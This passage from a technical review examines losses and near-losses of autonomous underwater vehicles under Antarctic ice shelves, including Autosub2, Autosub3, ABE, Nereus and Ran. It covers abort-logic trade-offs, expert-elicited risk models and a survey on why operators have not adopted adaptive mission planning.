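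The ship picked up the emergency beacon and could work out where the vehicle was, but according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action*, the team had no chance of recovering it. Griffiths and Trembanis explain that a remotely operated vehicle might reach an AUV a few hundred meters inside the edge of an ice shelf. Farther in, a crew could try drilling down with hot water, but that would be very expensive and require an accurate position. They note that only two AUVs had attempted missions under ice shelves by 2007, and that both had disappeared, one on its first such mission and Autosub2 on its second.

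Autosub2 was designed to release its beacon after either a critical failure or a complete loss of power. The beacon's signal therefore showed where the vehicle was but not why it had stopped, although Marine Technology News describes the signal as an indication that the vehicle had aborted.

*Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) attributes the loss to a technical failure on the vehicle, but says that nobody could identify the failure without examining the wreck. The board of inquiry instead assessed how likely each possible failure was. It considered an abort command and a loss of power equally likely, and an open circuit or a fault in the internal network the most likely cause of either.

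The board then estimated where the original fault had come from:

| Origin of the fault | Estimated likelihood |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing or assembly | 52% |
| Maintenance | 25% |
| Design | 14% |
| Operations | 7% |
| External factors | 1% |

These figures are expert opinions rather than failure rates. Griffiths and Trembanis report that the experts met and agreed on a single judgment, a method that risks groupthink, so the difference between 52 and 50 percent means little. The broader ranking is more useful. Assembly and maintenance together account for 77 percent, and would remain well ahead even if the estimates were moderately wrong. The board recommended paying particular attention to electrical connectors and wiring harnesses, because the vehicle had many connections and places where water could leak in.

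The board accepted that the team had followed sound engineering practices and considered reliability when making design decisions. But it criticized the lack of formal procedures for assessing reliability and technical risk, which it called "a major management weakness". This criticism concerns how people decided that the vehicle was ready, and does not mean that a formal assessment would have found the particular fault.

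The inquiry gives little reason to blame the mission script. The executive in the broader sense is harder to rule out as a cause, because it decides when to abort a mission. If the vehicle aborted, that may have been the correct response to a fault that would soon have stopped it anyway, or it may have ended a mission the vehicle could have finished.

Autosub3's fault list shows that unnecessary aborts were a realistic possibility. In July 2005, five months after the loss, a network failure made Autosub3 abort and surface. Much later, tests traced a general problem to bad crimp joints, where metal connectors are squeezed onto wires. The vehicle aborted again in May 2006, four minutes after diving. That summer, nearly three days into another mission, the unit that released the abort weight lost contact with the depth-control computer for 403 seconds and triggered an abort. The vehicle had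 other faults on that mission, so this abort may have been justified.

Each time, the vehicle was in open water, so the team could recover it and look for the cause. The same failures under Fimbul would have fit the half of the board's conclusion that involved an abort command. But they happened on a different vehicle, so they make an abort command more plausible without showing that one occurred.

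### Why surfacing is a bad response under ice

Autosub2 was 8 to 12 kg buoyant, and an abort made it more so. In open water that buoyancy brings a vehicle to the surface, but under an ice shelf it pins the vehicle against the ice. The vehicle's owners had a smaller warning in June 2000, when an Autosub hit an underwater cliff in the Strait of Sicily and got stuck beneath an overhang. Griffiths and colleagues report that a remotely operated vehicle recovered it.

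Whether a vehicle should surface after a fault depends on two probabilities:

> surface if P(rescue after surfacing here) > P(reaching open water despite the fault)

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose something triggers an abort on 5 percent of missions, and in 80 percent of those cases the vehicle could still have driven home:

| Response to the alarm | Open water | Under an ice shelf |
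|---|---|---|
| Surface at once | 99% recovered | 0% recovered |
| Drive to the recovery point | 80% recovered, plus most of the vehicles that fail on the way and float up | 80% recovered |

In open water, a rule to surface loses one vehicle in 2,000 missions. Under ice, that rule loses one in 20, while a rule to try to drive home loses one in 100. Over ten missions under ice, the chance of losing the vehicle is 40 percent if it surfaces and 10 percent if it tries to drive home.

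A 5 percent rate of serious trouble is plausible. In Autosub's first 240 missions, Griffiths and colleagues counted 11 (4.6 percent) with a high-impact fault while the vehicle was under way, although not all of these faults would have triggered an abort.

A better rule for aborting would not have helped if Autosub2 lost power, because the vehicle could not have moved. If the inquiry's even split was right, a different rule could have saved it in at most half the scenarios. The benefit would actually be smaller, since some faults that trigger an abort would also prevent the vehicle from getting home. Onboard software would have to distinguish those faults from a loose wire, even though either might first appear as a missing message.

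Woods Hole engineers made a similar comparison using the records of ABE and Sentry. *Nereid UI*, a set of slides by Bowen, Yoerger and colleagues about a vehicle for working under ice, classifies the failures in 350 dives. The failures total 65, and the engineers judged that 23 of them would have been fatal under ice. That is about 6.6 percent of dives, if no dive had more than one such failure. At that rate, the chance of losing the vehicle in ten independent dives under ice would be about 49 percent.

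Nine of the 65 failures were errors in the abort process, the second-largest category after thruster faults, which numbered 13. Another seven were mistakes in programming the mission. Together, abort and programming errors made up about a quarter of the failures, which suggests that an abort system needs as much testing as the mission itself.

### Autosub3 at Pine Island Glacier

Furlong of the National Oceanography Centre told Marine Technology Magazine (2022) that the centre was already building Autosub3 when Autosub2 disappeared. Marine Technology News instead lists the development of Autosub3 among the outcomes of Autosub2's loss. Autosub3 had early trials in July 2005, which fits Furlong's account.

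The inquiry had more influence on how the centre prepared the new vehicle. Two of its main recommendations were to develop a risk management strategy suited to AUVs and to analyze reliability before each campaign. Griffiths and Trembanis began designing a process along these lines. The team also tested Autosub3 in deep water off Norway in March 2007 and ran more reliability trials in June 2008.

Brito and Griffiths (2009), in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, report that Autosub3 still averaged a fault every 32 km before its next Antarctic campaign, compared with about 42 km for its predecessor. They attribute the higher fault rate to the severity of the trials. They label the earlier figures Autosub2, but the 216 missions, 50 faults and 2,125 km match the record of Autosub1 up to 1999, so the comparison is less direct than it looks. The share of faults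 caused by human error fell from 22 to 10 percent, which they credit to better operating practices.

The actuator that moves the stern fins flooded during the long mission in 2006, leaving the fins stuck, and engineers redesigned it. Later, Autosub6000 aborted a mission when the sensor that measures the position of these fins failed. Autosub3 used the same type of actuator and was about to leave for Antarctica, so Furlong and Brito investigated and tested the part (*Reliability Case Notes No. 4*, 2009).

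In January 2009, the American icebreaker *Nathaniel B. Palmer* carried Autosub3 to Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica. Jenkins, Dutrieux and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomous underwater vehicle exploration of the ocean cavity*, explain that each mission under the ice began with five hours in open water, enough to travel about 31 km at 1.7 m/s. During this time the crew monitored the vehicle and could send an abort signal, so they could catch early faults while surfacing was still safe. Contact ended when the vehicle was more than 5 km under the ice. The ship then left for other work and returned to the recovery point at the programmed time.

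Brito and Griffiths describe the eight missions:

| Mission | Plan | Total distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 427 | Test in open water | 37.5 km | Minor faults |
| 428, 429 and 430 | 30 km under the ice and back | 101, 113 and 107 km | Successful |
| 431 | Up to 60 km under the ice and back | 183 km | Hit the ice 55 km in and returned damaged |
| 432 | Test after repairs | 27 km | No faults |
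| 433 | 55 km under the ice and back | 157 km | Successful |
| 434 | 45 km under the ice, with legs to the south and north | 167 km | Successful |

On mission 431, Autosub3 was following the underside of the ice when the vehicle rose into a crevasse and hit the side wall, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Visit to the Pine Island Glacier*. A vehicle that keeps a fixed distance below the ice climbs where the underside rises, so it will climb into a crevasse. There it has ice on both sides, and a small change of depth no longer gives it a clear path ahead.

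Collision avoidance failed and triggered an emergency exception, which ended the mission early. The impact damaged the nose, the plumbing of a water sensor and a connector for the acoustic telemetry system. Autosub3 then navigated out of the crevasse and more than 55 km to the recovery point.

The mission executive's rule for following the ice led the vehicle into danger, but its response to the failed avoidance apparently brought the vehicle home instead of leaving it against the ice. Brito and Griffiths describe the mission as "aborted", which here meant ending the survey and returning, not surfacing on the spot.

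Jenkins and colleagues call the accident the only untoward incident of the campaign and describe the damage as minor. In *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV*, McPhail, Furlong and colleagues (2009) call it a "close scrape". Brito and Griffiths, who were assessing the risk of continuing, call it a high-impact incident. The damage was easy to repair, but a slightly different impact could have disabled the vehicle and led to its loss.

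The team replaced the damaged parts and ran a test dive. The centre's director then authorized the last two missions, after Brito and Griffiths had updated a risk estimate that was based on expert judgment. Scientists wanted those missions because the vehicle had discovered a ridge about 300 m high on the seabed. The vehicle was to track the seabed rather than the ice on the way in and out. That reduced the chance of following another crevasse upward, but the purpose stated in the request was to determine the ridge's shape, so any link between the plans and the accident is only an inference.

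*Exploration beneath Pine Island Glacier using AUTOSUB3* reports that the vehicle travelled 510 km under the ice in 94 hours. This was a remarkable result after the loss of Autosub2, but it does not show how much the new procedures reduced the risk. Autosub3 returned from all six missions, which is compatible at 95 percent confidence with a loss rate of up to 39 percent per mission.

Autosub3 later had another serious accident in the Celtic Sea. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3*, a faulty navigation sensor sent it in the wrong direction. It hit the seabed and got tangled in a discarded fishing net, which kept it from floating to the surface, the usual safeguard. Its emergency beacon gave the crew an approximate position, and another ship recovered it a few weeks later.

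### ABE, Nereus and Ran

ABE disappeared off Chile in March 2010. Its operators suspected that one of its glass buoyancy spheres had imploded and destroyed the others, but they had no wreck to examine. The Woods Hole list of 65 failures includes no implosion, so it apparently omits the loss of the vehicle.

The evidence is much better for Nereus, a Woods Hole vehicle that could dive to 11 km. Pilots on the ship usually controlled it through an optical fiber about a quarter of a millimeter thick. Slides published by UNOLS, the organization that coordinates American research ships, give a timeline of its last dive, in 2014. After the team had filmed the seabed and collected samples, all communication stopped at 13:02 GMT as Nereus lifted off the bottom.

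At about the same time, a team member below decks heard two loud sounds followed by a series of quieter ones, like popcorn popping. Nobody recorded this at the time, and the crew understood its significance only after finding debris. The crew repeatedly sent acoustic abort codes and got no reply. Nearly 13 hours after contact ended, someone on the bridge saw pieces of the vehicle floating.

The sounds and debris point strongly to an implosion. No abort could have saved Nereus if its structure had already failed. The slides also outline a planned analysis of the loss, with the same five categories of cause as the Autosub2 inquiry and a section of recommendations on ceramic housings. This suggests that the investigators suspected the housings, but the outline does not establish that they caused the loss.

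The University of Gothenburg's Ran left fewer clues about its loss. The Maritime Executive's *University of Gothenburg AUV Goes Missing Under Antarctic Ice Shelf* (2024) identifies it as a version of Kongsberg's HUGIN. Its operators programmed its route in advance and had no continuous contact with it under the ice. It completed several dives under Thwaites Glacier in January 2024 but did not return from the expedition's last planned dive. Accounts differ on whether it disappeared in late January or early February.

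The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, a research program that used Ran's data, says that the vehicle's last mission was to the Dotson Ice Shelf and that it is probably still there. The crew searched with acoustic equipment, a helicopter and drones but found nothing. Early reports placed the loss under nearby Thwaites Glacier.

In the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*, project leader Anna Wåhlin says only that "something unexpected happened under the ice". She suspected that the vehicle, Ran, had run into trouble and that something had then kept it from getting out. Her account could fit a collision, a navigation error, a failed thruster or a bad decision by the software. As of late 2026, no published inquiry appears to have explained this loss or the later loss of a similar vehicle.

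The National Oceanography Centre's *Understanding Ice Loss* reports that Autosub Long Range traveled more than 40 km beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf, so Ran's disappearance there does not show that the shelf is impassable. Ran might have encountered a different part of the shelf or tried to get closer to the ice. Its operators usually began a series of missions near the seabed and outside the ice, then worked toward close measurements of the underside. This let them learn about an unknown area gradually and leave the riskiest work until last.

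The four permanent losses compare as follows:

| Vehicle | Probable cause | Was the executive involved? | How certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autosub2, 2005 | Abort command or loss of power, probably after an assembly or maintenance fault | Possibly, if the abort was unnecessary | A formal inquiry rated the two causes equally likely |
| ABE, 2010 | Implosion of a glass sphere | Nothing suggests it | Operators' suspicion, without a wreck |
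| Nereus, 2014 | Implosion | Almost certainly not; people were controlling the dive | Strong evidence of an implosion, but weaker evidence of which part failed first |
| Ran, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | No established cause |

None of this evidence shows that choosing a planner, a set of behaviors or a state machine caused a loss. It also cannot rule out a poor decision by Autosub2 or Ran, because their logs are still under the ice.

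### Which failures changed practice

Engineers often improve a vehicle after an accident for several reasons at once. The link is clear only when someone involved identifies the failure as a reason for the change:

| Change | Earlier failure | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Formal risk process for Autosub campaigns | Loss of Autosub2 | Documented by Griffiths and Trembanis |
| Redesigned stern-fin actuator | Flooding on Autosub3 in 2006 | Documented by Brito and Griffiths |
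| Tests of the actuator's position sensor | Aborted Autosub6000 mission | Documented by Furlong and Brito |
| Test dive and new risk estimate at Pine Island | Collision on mission 431 | Documented by Brito and Griffiths |
| Minimum clearance of 90 m below the ice at Fimbul | Ice keel off Greenland | Inferred from the order of events |
| Tracking the seabed on the last Pine Island missions | Collision on mission 431 | Inferred; the scientists had another reason |
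| Returning to a safe place after a fault under ice | Loss of Autosub2 | Mostly inferred |

The monitored start at Pine Island came partly from Griffiths and colleagues, who had recommended in 2001, before the loss, following a vehicle at the beginning of a long mission. The later risk analysis gave the centre a way to decide how far to follow it.

Alternatives to surfacing also existed before 2005. In April 1996, a Canadian vehicle called Theseus laid a cable under Arctic sea ice on a 350 km round trip. On the way back, it failed to detect one of the acoustic beacons that marked its route, so its fault software parked it against the underside of the ice. Operators then sent it new instructions by sound, which worked because they were close enough to communicate with it. A vehicle parked under an ice shelf, 55 km from the edge, would be out of their reach and would stay there until its battery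 ran out.

Bowen and colleagues were designing an under-ice vehicle, Nereid UI, that had to manage without help if its optical fiber broke. They planned for it to wait in case contact resumed and then return by itself, possibly by homing on a sound source, retracing its path, or following the ice or the seabed. They based the design partly on the failures of ABE and Sentry, but their slides do not attribute the return function to the loss of Autosub2.

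The clearest later example is *nupiri muka*, an AUV that the University of Tasmania began operating in 2017. King (2021) writes in *Robotic exploration beneath the ice* that Autosub2's loss would shape the management of all later missions. Before its first Antarctic season, the Tasmanian team spent three days collecting advice on working under ice from a panel of experts. Steve McPhail of the Autosub team, Andrew Bowen of Woods Hole and Anna Wåhlin helped write the resulting recommendations, which passed lessons from earlier missions directly to the new project.

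The Tasmanian missions used a small set of standard tasks, which in simplified form work like this:

```
DIVE     at working depth, below the ship  -> LOITER
LOITER   order to proceed, sent by sound   -> OUT
         no order before time runs out     -> wait for help
OUT      end point reached                 -> BACK
         fault, or no way past an obstacle -> BACK
BACK     at the safe loiter point          -> LOITER
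```

The most important transition is the timeout in LOITER, which keeps the vehicle outside the ice so that it can't start the dangerous part of the mission without hearing from the operators. On the newer Autosub vehicles, by contrast, an expired timeout normally starts the next task. If a fault occurs farther along, the vehicle turns around while it can still move. Before a long mission, the team also ran a short version of the same path that stopped just before the edge of the ice, so that mistakes in the script would appear while they could still recover the vehicle.

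The team used this approach on three missions under the Sørsdal ice shelf in 2019, the longest reaching 700 m inside. In 2020 they used it on six missions under sea ice near Thwaites, the longest reaching 30 km. The vehicle returned from all nine. These missions were shorter than Autosub3's, and most were under sea ice, so they tested the procedure more than endurance beneath an ice shelf.

Returning after a fault also depends on a safe route back. The vehicle needs working propulsion and a good estimate of its position, and where the ice is moving, a passage that was open on the way in may have closed. Autosub2 needed three attempts to return after it met the keel off Greenland, even though it had no fault or navigation error at the time.

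## Expert judgment on risk and on why planners were not adopted

Too few AUVs have traveled under ice shelves for anyone to calculate a reliable loss rate from experience. After the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2, the National Oceanography Centre therefore asked outside experts to estimate the chance of losing its successor, Autosub3. In 2012 a separate survey began asking developers and users why adaptive mission planning, in which a vehicle changes its mission in response to what it measures, had not reached working AUVs.

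### Ten outside experts and 63 faults

At first, Gwyn Griffiths of the centre alone judged which faults would have lost the vehicle. The early analysis treated each fault as either fatal or harmless, and a later one added a middle value of 25 percent. Critics objected that one person with close ties to the Autosub team should not make these judgments alone. In 2007 Griffiths and Trembanis responded by recruiting experts from outside the centre, partly at a symposium in New Hampshire.

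Researchers asked experts for the probability that each fault in Autosub3's history would lead to the vehicle's loss in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Counting past losses would not have given these probabilities, even if there had been more losses to count. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* explains that a loss rate does not show how a particular fault and a particular environment combine to cause a loss.

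*Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008) reports the answers of the ten experts, who came from the United States, Canada and Australia and had between 1.5 and 24 years of experience. Half had worked in polar regions. Eight answered the question directly. Three answered a version in which they first judged whether survival or loss was more likely, and one of them completed both questionnaires. The main risk model used only the eight direct sets of answers.

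The number of faults differs between reports because the list grew:

| Missions | New faults | Who judged them | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384–422, July 2005 to March 2007 | 63 | Outside experts | 63 |
| 423–426, June 2008 | 4 | Three of the centre's own experts | 67 |
| 427–434, Pine Island Glacier, 2009 | 2 | The same three | 69 |

Brito and Griffiths say at one point that the experts judged all 67 faults, but the outsiders never saw the last four.

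### How far the experts disagreed

Each expert also rated their confidence in every answer from 1 to 5, and the analysts used these ratings as weights:

> pooled probability = Σ (weight × probability) / Σ weight

The estimated risk depended on the formula used to combine the experts' judgments. In July 2005, Autosub3's homing failed and it set off in an uncontrolled direction. The experts' estimates of the probability that such a fault would cause the vehicle's loss under an ice shelf ranged from 1 to 90 percent. Their weighted average was 48 percent, but a formula that multiplies the estimates instead of adding them gave 24 percent. The analysts rejected the second formula because a single estimate of zero makes the combined result zero, and at least one expert had given zero for 35 of the 63 faults when judging the risk in open water.

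The experts' average answers varied widely:

| Environment | Lowest average from one expert | Highest average from one expert | Pooled probability for the median fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.2% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Coastal water | 0.3% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| Sea ice | 1.7% | 28% | 8.8% |
| Ice shelf | 7.1% | 39% | 17% |

All the experts thought ice shelves were more dangerous than open water, but their estimates of the danger varied widely. They knew that both AUVs sent under ice shelves by then had disappeared, which may have raised their estimates.

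Some of the disagreement came from terse descriptions. On mission 385, Autosub3 headed off out of control after engineers removed a sonar that measured currents. One expert put the chance of losing the vehicle from such a fault in open water at 80 percent, assuming that it was 15 km away and that the systems for tracking and stopping it had also failed. Another assumed that those systems still worked and put the chance at 0.1 percent. Both answers are reasonable given their assumptions, but averaging them produces an estimate that fits neither situation.

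Brito and colleagues made 16 recommendations for resolving such differences, mostly by asking experts to reconsider. They expected this to lower the overall risk estimate, because every answer they had queried was unusually high. But experts can also misunderstand a fault and rate it too low, so rechecking only the high answers would bias the result downward. The estimates published after the 2009 campaign match the first-round figures, so they apparently include no revisions.

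The analysts divided the experts into optimists and pessimists for each environment. For ice shelves, they classed only two as optimists and six as pessimists. These labels describe general tendencies that do not hold for every fault. When a recovery line jammed the propeller, for instance, the optimists put the chance of loss under an ice shelf at 98 percent and the pessimists at 83 percent.

### From faults to a survival curve

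To turn these judgments into a risk for a mission of a given length, the team adapted the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. In the original method a patient either dies or leaves the study alive. Autosub3 had survived all its faults, so the adapted version counts each fault as a fraction of a death:

> *S*(*r*) = product of [1 − *P*(*eᵢ*) / *nᵢ*] for all faults at distances below *r*

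*S*(*r*) is the chance of surviving *r* km, *P*(*eᵢ*) is the judged probability that fault *i* would lose the vehicle, and *nᵢ* is the number of records that reach at least that fault's distance. A record is either a fault or a mission without one.

Here is the calculation for three invented faults on ten invented missions, with no more than one fault per mission:

| Distance of fault | Records still at risk | Judged chance of loss | Factor | Chance of surviving past this distance |
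|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 10 | 80% | 1 − 0.80/10 = 0.92 | 92% |
| 50 km | 6 | 30% | 1 − 0.30/6 = 0.95 | 87% |
| 120 km | 3 | 60% | 1 − 0.60/3 = 0.80 | 70% |

A 60 km mission would have a 13 percent chance of losing the vehicle. The experts considered the first fault more dangerous than the last, but the last reduces estimated survival the most because only three records reach 120 km. The estimated risk of a long mission can therefore depend on a few judgments about a few long missions.

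The model apparently enters each fault at the total length of its mission, not at the point where the fault occurred. Mission 408, for example, was 302.5 km long, but one of its faults would have appeared on the first dive. The crew found other faults on deck before launch. Entering such early faults at the end of a mission makes them look like risks that develop late.

### The estimate for Pine Island Glacier

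For a whole campaign, the analysts multiplied the survival chances of its missions. The smallest useful set for the 2009 expedition was three missions of 60 km in open water and three of 60 km under the ice shelf. On the optimistic model, the chance of bringing Autosub3 back from all six was:

> 0.994³ × 0.912³ = 0.745

This gave a 26 percent chance of losing the vehicle. The full plan added three missions of 120 km under the ice. The centre's director set a limit for each version of the plan, using a method that took into account the vehicle's cost, its past use and the owner's appetite for risk:

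| Plan | Predicted chance of loss, optimistic to pessimistic | Director's limit | Monitored run needed before each mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest set, no sea ice | 26–56% | 10% | 28 km |
| Smallest set, with sea ice | 40–81% | 17% | 33 km |
| Full set, no sea ice | 53–86% | 20% | 43 km |
| Full set, with sea ice | 64–96% | 23% | 48 km |

The 53 percent figure is slightly too high because the appendix gives one open-water mission a 5.6 percent chance of loss instead of 0.6 percent. Correcting this lowers the total to 51 percent.

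Every predicted risk was well above its limit, so the team looked for precautions to reduce it. The most important was to monitor the vehicle in open water before it went under the ice. The survival curve fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 km but by only 2 more over the next 70 km. A vehicle that had completed the first 30 km without serious trouble would therefore have about a 98 percent chance (0.88/0.90) of surviving the next 70 km.

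The analysts also removed mission 402's faults from the record because engineers had redesigned the actuator that moves the stern fins. One of these faults was an abort that the fault list described only as "possibly" a side effect of actuator or motor problems. Repairs can also introduce faults. In March 2007 a newly designed rudder actuator overheated and seized on its first mission, and the analysts kept that fault in the model.

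With these changes, the predicted losses were 10, 17, 20 and 23 percent. The analysts had lengthened the monitored run until the predictions matched the director's limits. They also used only the optimistic model, so the estimates for travel under the ice shelf depended on the judgments of two experts. Griffiths's earlier solo estimate for the smallest set, before any precautions, was 33 to 48 percent. The eight outsiders gave a similar range, 26 to 56 percent, but they worked from fault descriptions that Griffiths had written.

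When the expedition arrived, it found no sea ice in front of the glacier. After the collision on mission 431, the centre's three experts put the chance of losing the vehicle in such an accident at 58 percent. With the accident added, the model predicted a 9 percent chance of loss over the two remaining missions, assuming a 48 km monitored run before each. The actual runs must have been shorter. If the recorded distances include the monitored run, missions 433 and 434 covered only about 47 and 37 km outside the ice, including the trip back to the ship.

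Autosub3 returned, but one campaign is a weak test of these risk estimates, because the vehicle would survive 80 percent of the time if the risk were 20 percent and half the time if it were 50 percent. The process still gave the director a consistent way to decide whether to continue, and it identified the start of a mission as the best time to watch the vehicle. The centre used the process again for a deployment at the glacier in 2013.

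The later Bayesian version adjusts the experts' probabilities for the thickness and concentration of sea ice and the ship's icebreaking ability. This lets a team plan for new conditions without questioning the whole panel again, but the adjustments are also expert judgments.

### Faults in mission control and aborts

Nine of the first 67 faults concerned mission control or the abort system:

| Fault | Pooled chance of loss, open water | Pooled chance of loss, ice shelf |
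|---|---|---|
| Abort after the unit holding the abort weight lost contact for 403 seconds | 4.7% | 75% |
| Abort after a network failure, July 2005 | 2.1% | 70% |
| Mission timer set to 3 hours instead of 14 | 0.1% | 67% |
| Homing mode did not end after two minutes | 4.3% | 62% |
| Abort weight would not load properly; found before launch | 1.6% | 37% |
| Abort four minutes after diving | 1.7% | 33% |
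| Vehicle held its last heading after operators stopped homing | 4.7% | 24% |
| Programming mistake made a holding pattern time out | 0.6% | 7% |
| No depth mode commanded, so the vehicle went too deep and aborted | 0.5% | 5% |

Outside experts judged all the faults except the timer fault, which the centre's own experts judged. A configuration tool had set the timer wrongly, which ended mission 426 early. In open water, ending early loses some data, but under an ice shelf it could stop a working vehicle where nobody can reach it. Brito and Griffiths thought it best to remove the timer from the mission control system. That would eliminate the fault, but the vehicle would then need another way to end a stuck mission.

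The two homing faults show how uncertain these percentages are. In both, a configuration error kept the vehicle on an old heading, yet the panel rated one at 62 percent and the other at 24. The panel gave the last fault in the table a low rating because the crew would probably notice it on the first dive, while the vehicle was still close to the ship.

### The survey on adaptive planning

Griffiths also helped write the first study of why operators were not using adaptive planning, *The Role of adaptive mission planning and control* (Brito, Bose and colleagues, 2012). It identified the complexity of the mathematics and the growing demand for numerical risk assessments as obstacles. Of the possible reasons, the nine experts who took part put the most confidence, 26 percent, in the shortage of demonstration trials.

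The larger survey ran online from October 2012 and collected answers from 25 developers and users with a combined 237 years of experience. Twelve worked for research laboratories, eight for private companies and five for government institutions. Each expert divided 100 percent among five possible explanations, then divided three of those explanations into more specific causes. The confidence in a specific cause is the product of the shares along its branch:

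> 40% for uncertain behavior × 60% of that for too few trials = 24%

These were the averages:

| Explanation | Average confidence | Specific causes |
|---|---|---|
| Operators are unsure how the vehicle will behave | 37.3% | Too few demonstration trials (23.7%); missing risk documentation (7.4%); no numerical risk assessment (6.2%) |
| People do not understand the technology | 22.9% | Too complex (12.4%); poorly explained (5.8%); not publicized widely enough (4.8%) |
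| The benefits are too small | 18.1% | None |
| It costs too much | 16.0% | No defined development process (8.2%); unclear development costs (7.8%) |
| The legal position is uncertain | 5.8% | None |

A shortage of trials ranked first among the reasons, but the survey found too little evidence to settle on a single one. The shortage accounts for about 64 percent (23.7/37.3) of the confidence placed in the first explanation, a share that applies only within that explanation. It does not measure how many experts blamed the shortage or how much of the problem more trials would remove.

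### What the experts wrote

One respondent wrote that "by far the biggest issue is trust". Others explained that operators are reluctant to give an expensive vehicle full freedom when they cannot track it continuously. Another said this concern was sometimes well founded, because people had failed to predict what the vehicle would do. Existing software made prediction even harder, since nobody fully understood how a planner would interact with it or with its error-recovery procedures.

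Several answers concerned incentives. A scientist who needs a map has little reason to risk losing it by trying a new planner, especially when ship time is expensive. One expert estimated that adaptive planning offered no significant benefit on at least 75 percent of dives, because those dives followed standard mapping patterns. The same expert suggested surrounding a planner with fixed safety rules, as GALE's developers later did near the wind farm.

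Another expert doubted that the planner belonged on the vehicle, because an AUV's sensors cover a small area and a computer ashore could make better decisions by combining data from many sources. This objection is strongest for gliders and other vehicles that surface often, and weaker for a vehicle that spends hours out of contact near something it has just discovered.

The survey also included comments from three scientists outside the main group. One had worked with an AUV that could adapt its route to follow squid, but the system was fully operational on only one of 50 missions. This scientist blamed funding agencies that wanted as much data as possible and did not necessarily want to pay for autonomy. Another said sponsors had been satisfied with regular grid surveys. The AUV was in the water for only a small part of an expedition, so finishing a survey sooner would have saved little.

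These comments suggest that the lack of trials is partly a result of operators' distrust. Operators want to see more successful trials before they trust a planner, but they are unwilling to provide ship time for trials of a planner they don't trust. The survey recommended agreeing on what counts as success, such as finding a target or finding it quickly. Groups without adaptive software could then set missions for groups that have it. Those missions would be more convincing than a demonstration designed by the planner's own developers.

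### How much weight the answers deserve

The answers varied by profession. Engineers put 42 percent of the weight on too few trials, while researchers put 20 percent on it. Researchers put 29 percent on complexity and only 5 percent on small benefits, while technologists put 27 percent on small benefits. Each group had only four or five members, so these differences may be due to chance, though it would be natural for the people developing adaptive planning to see more value in it than its potential users do.

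The published grouping also contradicts itself by listing the same expert as both a researcher and a manager. This expert gives 100 percent to people not understanding the technology in one passage, but calls the algorithms "reasonably well understood" in another. The survey reports several statistically significant differences between professions, but it applied a test meant for counts to average percentages. The result also depends on which group comes first. The *p*-value is below 0.005 when managers are compared with engineers, but 0.044 when engineers are compared with managers.

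The choice of questions also shaped the results. The method requires the explanations to be mutually exclusive, but they overlap. For example, a planner may have had few trials because trials are expensive. The low score for legal uncertainty is weak evidence because no legal experts took part.

The survey and the Autosub3 exercise also drew on the same small community. Neil Bose, who judged Autosub3's faults, was another author of the 2012 paper. That paper proposed probability as the right way to measure the risk of adaptive systems. Griffiths and Mario Brito, the lead author of both projects, already specialized in measuring risk this way. Their experience made them well qualified to study the problem, but it may also have led them to overestimate the importance of a lack of risk assessment.

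The Autosub3 estimates can be checked against observations, although this would take many more missions under ice. The survey's answers are harder to check. If a shortage of trials had been the main obstacle to adopting planners, adoption should have increased as trials accumulated. Several groups have held trials since 2012, but their vehicles, missions and planners differed so much that slow adoption would not refute the explanation.

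No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated these questions, so it is unclear whether attitudes have changed. Thierauf and Scheutz (2026) measured how often Sentry's dives went to plan, not whether operators would trust a planner. Teams were letting planners control vehicles at sea in 2025, but cautiously, as in the trials with Sentry and GALE.
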